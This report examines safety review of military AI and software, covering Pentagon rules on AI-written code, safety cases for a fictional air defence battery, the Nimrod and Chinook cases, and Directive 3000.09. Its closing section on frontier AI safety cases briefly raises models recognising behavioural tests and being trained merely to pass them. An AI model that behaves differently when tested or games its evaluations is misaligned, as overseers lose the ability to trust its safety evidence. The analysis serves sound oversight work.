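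*Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) notes that developers remain accountable for code that AI writes. The Pentagon instruction classes this code as unverified. A person must review any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function for safety implications and subtle bugs, and must approve it. These requirements are sound and would apply if an AI tool rewrote the hypothetical battery's corridor interlock.

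The instruction does not specify how thorough the review must be or define "safety-critical". If an AI tool changes 20,000 lines in a day and a reviewer can properly check 200 lines an hour, the review would take 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. A reviewer under pressure to release the software the next morning, like the battery's operator, would have formal authority to refuse but too little time to find a reason. AI can also write the tests, and the instruction does not require someone else to write them. If the same tool writes both the code and the tests and misreads a requirement the same way in each, the code will pass despite the error.

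For software that contains AI, such as the battery's network, the military must identify the risks of each use, set measurable performance benchmarks, and confirm before deployment that the results are satisfactory. It must keep monitoring those benchmarks in service. Teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software, which should help investigators work out what changed between two releases.

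The instruction is a useful start on controlling updates, but it leaves out the hardest parts. It sets no rules for retraining and does not require a new hazard analysis after a change. It requires monitoring but does not specify when poor results should restrict or stop a system's use. Software safety is one of eight items in a list that otherwise mostly concerns cybersecurity and resilience. The references include neither MIL-STD-882E nor Directive 3000.09. Both still apply to weapons, but a software team that follows only the new instruction could overlook them.

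Some of its advice could also conflict with safety work. It tells teams to test continuously rather than treat testing as a final gate, whereas MIL-STD-882E requires an official to accept the risk before anyone is exposed to it. Officials must also accept standard evidence from other software projects to avoid repeating assessments. Such evidence can show where a component came from or whether it has known security flaws, but it is poor evidence of safety in a new weapon because the earlier assessment may have assumed different conditions, as Patriot's designers did when they expected batteries to move every few hours.

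## The safety argument and who accepts the risk

By the time a weapon is ready to field, its development program has accumulated hazard records, code analyses, test results and lists of known faults. The official who decides whether to field it cannot check all of them, so engineers have to explain why the evidence shows that the weapon is safe enough, and where the evidence falls short.

### A safety case for the example battery

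Engineers divide a safety case's overall claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. An argument connects each piece of evidence to its claim. That argument is often the weakest part of the case, because tests rarely cover exactly what the claim covers.

Suppose the designers of the invented air defence battery have added the separate firing-limit computer, the radar picture from headquarters and the 25-second check for slow tracks. They claim that the battery is acceptably safe for defending an airfield while friendly aircraft fly nearby. Part of their case might look like this:

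| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The battery will not fire at an aircraft in a friendly corridor | A separate computer blocks the launch, whatever the network's label | Code analysis and 39,000 trials without a failure |
| The network rarely labels friendly aircraft hostile | The test recordings resemble wartime traffic | No false hostile labels on 10,000 friendly tracks, including 30 from helicopters with dead transponders |
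| The operator rejects most false hostile labels on slow tracks | The operator has time and independent information | Crews rejected all 29 false labels planted in exercises |

A reviewer might test this case on an allied helicopter with a dead transponder outside the corridor, where the first claim does not help. With 30 clean tracks, the network could still mislabel up to 9.5 percent of such helicopters, and with 29 clean exercises, operators could still miss up to 9.8 percent of those errors. If the two kinds of error are independent, the battery could fire at up to about 0.9 percent of these helicopters. Over 30 such flights, the chance of at least one shootdown could be as high as 24 percent.

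The real figure may be far lower, but the evidence does not show that. The team could collect more helicopter recordings, or it could narrow the claim by requiring headquarters to confirm every slow track while helicopters are out. The crew's orders must then include that restriction, or the safety case will not match how the weapon is used in the field.

Leveson warned in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people asked to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. One remedy is to record the best reason for doubting each claim. For the second claim, that reason might be that all 30 helicopter tracks came from three flights.

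### Who signs for the risk

In the United States, a higher risk needs a more senior signature. MIL-STD-882E leaves the choice of official to the Pentagon's acquisition rules, which assign the levels as follows:

| Risk level | Who accepts it |
|---|---|
| High | The service's most senior acquisition official |
| Serious | The program executive officer, who oversees a group of related programs |
| Medium or low | The program manager |

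Senior officials are less tied to one program's schedule and can compare its risks with those of other programs. The rule also gives a program manager a reason to reduce a serious risk before asking someone else to accept it. But the manager can also avoid asking by rating the risk lower. The battery's team rated fratricide as remote, which makes it a serious risk. If the team had rated it as improbable, the risk would be medium, and the manager responsible for delivering the battery on time could accept it.

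Officials accept risks one hazard at a time, which can hide the total. Suppose a weapon has 40 independent hazards, each with a chance of just under one in 1,000 of killing someone during the weapon's life. On the standard's example scale, that probability is remote, so each hazard is a serious risk. The chance that at least one of them kills someone is about 4 percent, which is probable on the same scale, and a catastrophic mishap at that level is a high risk. The executive officer could accept all 40 without anyone more senior considering the total.

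### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Escaped fuel had probably touched a hot-air duct. That danger had existed for decades, and the aircraft's recent safety case should have identified it.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer whom the government appointed to investigate, published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He found that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, left about 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified", but gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. The defence company QinetiQ, which was supposed to provide independent advice, supported the work without reading BAE's reports. The Ministry of Defence's project team put a relatively junior person in charge and supervised the work poorly.

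All three organisations tended to assume that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork to document this. The record was weaker evidence than it looked, because engineers had extended the hot-air system and added mid-air refuelling after the aircraft entered service. In November 2004, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, but nobody re-examined the safety case in response.

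Involving three organisations added little protection because each relied on the others. The battery's program could make the same mistake if the contractor assumed that the Army would check the helicopter data and the Army assumed that an outside adviser already had. Each signature should therefore come with a record of what the signer examined.

Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" and make them shorter, easier to understand and less dependent on outside consultants. A short document that listed open hazards on its first page would have been harder to misunderstand than BAE's reports, though a new name would not have made anyone read them. Haddon-Cave also recommended an independent airworthiness regulator, and the ministry created the Military Aviation Authority in 2010.

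### The Chinook Mk2

Officials can also release an aircraft despite a clear warning. The RAF's Chinook Mk2 helicopter had a new digital system, FADEC, that controlled the fuel supply to its engines. The ministry's test centre at Boscombe Down needed to verify the software, and a contractor, EDS-Scicon, analysed the code. The contractor stopped after examining about 18 percent of it and finding 486 anomalies. Boscombe Down concluded that it could not verify the software and wanted it rewritten. The ministry released the Mk2 for service in November 1993 with the software unchanged.

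The test centre at Boscombe Down had to establish whether the evidence for the software's safety was good enough, and it concluded that it was not. The ministry had reasonable grounds to disagree, because an anomaly in code analysis can be a harmless departure from good practice, the manufacturers considered the software safe, and Boscombe Down had not shown that the software would cause an accident. Officials who overrule such a finding by a test centre should still explain what other evidence they are relying on and how they will limit the risk.

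On 2 June 1994, a Chinook Mk2 flew into a hillside on the Mull of Kintyre in Scotland, killing all 29 people on board. Two senior RAF officers found the pilots grossly negligent. In 2011, an independent review led by Lord Philip recommended that the government set that finding aside, and it did. The helicopter had no flight data recorder or cockpit voice recorder. Investigators found no evidence that FADEC, the digital engine control system, had caused the crash, but nobody has established the cause. The decision to release the helicopter into service was open to criticism whether or not the software contributed to the crash.

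The ministry later had the opposite problem with the Chinook Mk3. Boeing delivered eight from 2001, but the ministry had not secured the access to software needed to show that they met British safety standards. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending, reported in *Chinook Mk3 Helicopters* (2008) that the helicopters still could not fly on operations, at a time when British troops in Afghanistan were short of them. Refusing to accept unverified software can therefore also do harm, by leaving troops without equipment they need. The ministry could have avoided much of this problem by requiring the necessary access in the original contract. A contract for the battery's network would also need to cover access to its training data, development records and test results.

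### The Pentagon's senior review

Some autonomous weapons need approval from senior Pentagon officials as well as the usual risk acceptance. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires two reviews:

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
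| Human judgement | The design allows for it | Demonstrations of the system and its training show that operators can exercise it |
| Testing | Plans are in place | Tests have assessed performance in realistic conditions, including enemy action |
| Later problems | The design minimises failures and their consequences | The program can monitor changes and reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

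The first review also covers the weapon's limits in time and area. If the weapon cannot complete an attack within those limits, it must stop or get operator input. A weapon that has already passed needs both reviews again if its algorithms, targets, missions or environment change substantially. The directive does not define "substantially", so it is unclear how much retraining would count.

The directive's testing rules apply more widely and cover semi-autonomous weapons such as the battery. Programs must test both hardware and software, look for unexpected behaviour, and check that later changes have not weakened critical safety features. They must also show that developers can quickly reprogram algorithms using new data.

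None of these rules sets a maximum error rate. The directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but does not specify any. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. Including the mission is sensible, since a weapon that never fires would be useless. But the definition leaves the officials to decide what is acceptable.

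The directive also does not ban any type of weapon. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, told reporters this when the current version came out in 2023, according to Breaking Defense. Its new procedures addressed a practical problem with the 2012 version. A source quoted by Breaking Defense said it had not necessarily been clear whom to ask for a review or how to start one.

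### Exemptions and waivers

The example battery is exempt from the senior review because an operator approves every target. It would probably remain exempt in a mode that fired unless the operator objected, because the directive also exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend occupied bases against urgent or mass attacks, provided they are meant to target only equipment such as missiles and drones. Programs must document why an exemption applies, both before formal development and before fielding.

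This exemption is reasonable because armed forces have used such defences for decades and may have only seconds to stop a missile. But the exemption depends on what the weapon is intended to attack, and the main hazard is that the weapon will misidentify its target. A Patriot battery defending a base against missiles in automatic mode could qualify today, even though Patriot batteries misidentified targets in 2003.

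A program can also avoid the review when there is an urgent military need. Any of the four senior officials involved can ask the deputy defense secretary to waive it. The waiver does not cover the separate section on testing, so the program still has to test the weapon.

The defense secretary must now notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of issuing one of these waivers, describing the weapon and giving the reason and the expected duration, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The requirement also covers waivers under any directive that replaces 3000.09. However, Congress may learn of a waiver only after troops have started using the weapon, and exempt weapons do not need a waiver.

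### The missing update

The presidential order of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive. There was still no public sign of a new version in early December, so the January 2023 text is the latest available. The Pentagon could have made changes without publishing them. The same order called for a classified annex to the presidential memorandum, but that is a separate document.

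The White House order requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and requires agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. An update could therefore make the review stricter, faster or both. The order also called for standard methods of testing national security AI by 3 October. These could supply some of the thresholds the directive lacks, but officials may classify them.

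NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, published a few weeks after the order, quotes a defense official who said that under the directive a person "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive does not require a person in the loop in the usual sense, because it also covers autonomous weapons, and a commander might exercise the required judgement before activating one.

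Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about an update because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. But he thought Congress should put the human role in decisions about force into law. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, warned that any policy could be out of date within six months. Congress could meet both concerns by putting the basic duties in law and leaving technical test methods to guidance that the Pentagon can revise more easily.

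### The Senate's proposals

Two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, proposed a law of this kind in June. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026) would write much of the directive's review into law, with several changes:

- The under secretary for research and engineering would conduct both reviews, consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before fielding.
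- Each approval would last three years, and weapons approved or exempted under the current directive would eventually need a new review.
- The Pentagon's operational test office, which has recently lost much of its staff, would be responsible for ensuring that systems work in realistic conditions.
- The defense secretary would report to Congress every year until 2037.

The three-year limit would be an improvement, because a weapon's operating conditions can change even if its software does not. But moving the decision from three officials to one would remove some independent judgement. An under secretary for research and engineering might also be reluctant to reject a technology that the same office had promoted.

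The battery might need less review under the bill if it fired unless someone objected than it would now, when an operator approves every shot. The proposed review covers "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as autonomous weapons, so it would seem to include the battery's network as it is used now. But the bill exempts operator-supervised autonomous weapons that intercept urgent attacks, which could include the battery if it fired by default. The bill does not make clear whether the network inside an exempt weapon would still need its own review.

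Another exemption would allow weapons without continuous human monitoring if the secretary found them safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives. The secretary would have to notify Congress, and any congressional defense committee could block the exemption by objecting within 30 days. The comparison is a good idea in principle, since operators who are too slow or badly trained can make a weapon less safe or reliable. Its value would depend on whether the Pentagon tested both versions under the same conditions.

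The Senate Armed Services Committee included much of the Coons–Reed bill in its draft of the annual defense policy act, which it finished on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee's text would also require weapons to record the data and logic they used to select targets. It would create a repository of incidents involving autonomous weapons and military AI, covering failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The bill did not include the repository.

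Reports of near misses would be especially valuable. Patriot crews saw false missile tracks before the 2003 shootdowns, and Gettysburg's crew logged repeated IFF failures before firing at friendly jets. A shared repository might help another unit recognise such a pattern before anyone dies. It would work only if crews could report problems without automatically facing punishment, and if someone had the authority to restrict a weapon after seeing the reports. Analysts would also need to know how often units used each weapon, because ten incidents in 100 engagements would be much more worrying than ten in 100,000.

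None of these provisions appears to have become law. The House Armed Services Committee approved its own version of the defense act on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026), and the two chambers have to agree on a single text. Price reported on 26 October, in *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* (2026), that Congress was still considering safeguards for autonomous systems.

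### Delay as a risk

While Congress considers more review, the Pentagon is trying to speed up approval of counter-drone weapons. In his first memo, dated 28 September, Hegseth told officials to treat delays as operational risks. Under the "corrected copy" of 5 November, they are to record a delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". Vincent reports that the changes from the previously published version mainly concerned who handles legal reviews.

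According to *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026), the September policy lets officials give interim or conditional approvals when tests indicate that the risk is low or manageable. If an official takes more than 30 days to decide, the requester must notify the defense secretary's office. The services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Vincent (2026) adds in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that a Pentagon task force will keep a shared collection of hazard assessments and approved safety measures.

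Much of this is reasonable. Drones have repeatedly flown over US bases without permission, and a base with no defences is exposed while officials debate. Repeating an identical review takes time that engineers could spend on a new hazard. An official who refuses to approve a weapon should be able to explain why. A shared hazard record could help one service learn from another's mistakes.

Two bases might use the same jammer or gun in the same configuration, but one might be next to a busy civilian airport. If officials applying these rules treat this as the same use, they could miss the most important difference. Retraining a network should also count as a material change. An official who delays a weapon has to explain the decision straight away, but the published accounts describe no matching duty to report approvals that later prove unsafe, so an official who approves a weapon too early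 may never have to explain why.

The army should weigh the risk of waiting against the risk of fratricide. Suppose the fictional airfield has a 2 percent chance each month of a fatal drone attack, and the battery would stop three-quarters of such attacks. Waiting a month would then add 1.5 percentage points to the chance of deaths at the airfield. If another month of testing would cut the chance of fratricide during the battery's first year from 3 percent to 1 percent, the delay is worthwhile, assuming an attack and a fratricide would kill similar numbers of people. If the monthly chance of an attack is instead 4 percent, waiting adds 3 percentage points, and the army should field the battery now.

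Officials will rarely know these figures so precisely, but writing down their estimates would expose their assumptions. They might also find a better option than unconditional approval or delay. The army could field the battery immediately but require headquarters to confirm slow tracks until the helicopter tests are complete. This conditional approval can protect both the airfield and the helicopters, provided the condition has an expiry date and someone checks that crews follow it.

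In *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*, Vincent (2026) reports on a new memorandum of understanding between federal agencies. An agreement to protect civilians is useful, but someone still has to turn it into limits on where and when each weapon can operate.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, face a similar decision before each release. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four kinds of argument that a developer could make:

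| Argument | Example |
|---|---|
| Inability | The model is not capable of causing a catastrophe |
| Control | Safeguards would stop the model even if it tried |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause a catastrophe but will reliably not do so |
| Deference | A credible AI adviser judges the model to be safe |

The battery's safety case relies mostly on control by its firing limits and operator. For a frontier model, the simplest argument is inability, meaning that the model is too weak to cause harm. That argument fails as the model improves, and developers then have to rely more on safeguards or on the model's own behaviour. Behavioural tests provide weaker support if the model can recognise them. If developers defer to an adviser's judgement instead, they must first establish that the adviser is trustworthy.

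In a military program, the contractor usually produces the evidence and a government official accepts the risk. An AI company usually sets the standard, runs the tests, writes the argument and decides whether to release the model. Outside evaluators may test the model, but they usually cannot stop a release. Under the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, participating companies give regulators a safety report on their most capable models, but they do not have to wait for approval.

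The Nimrod case shows that letting outsiders decide is not enough if they do not examine the evidence. An outside reviewer would need to see the release standard before testing began, and then all the results and any changes the company made to the standard.

The same reviewer would need new tests for a replacement model. If developers train a model until it passes the tests its predecessor failed, they may fix only the behaviour those tests measure, just as the battery's designers could fix the problem for one type of helicopter and leave another at risk.
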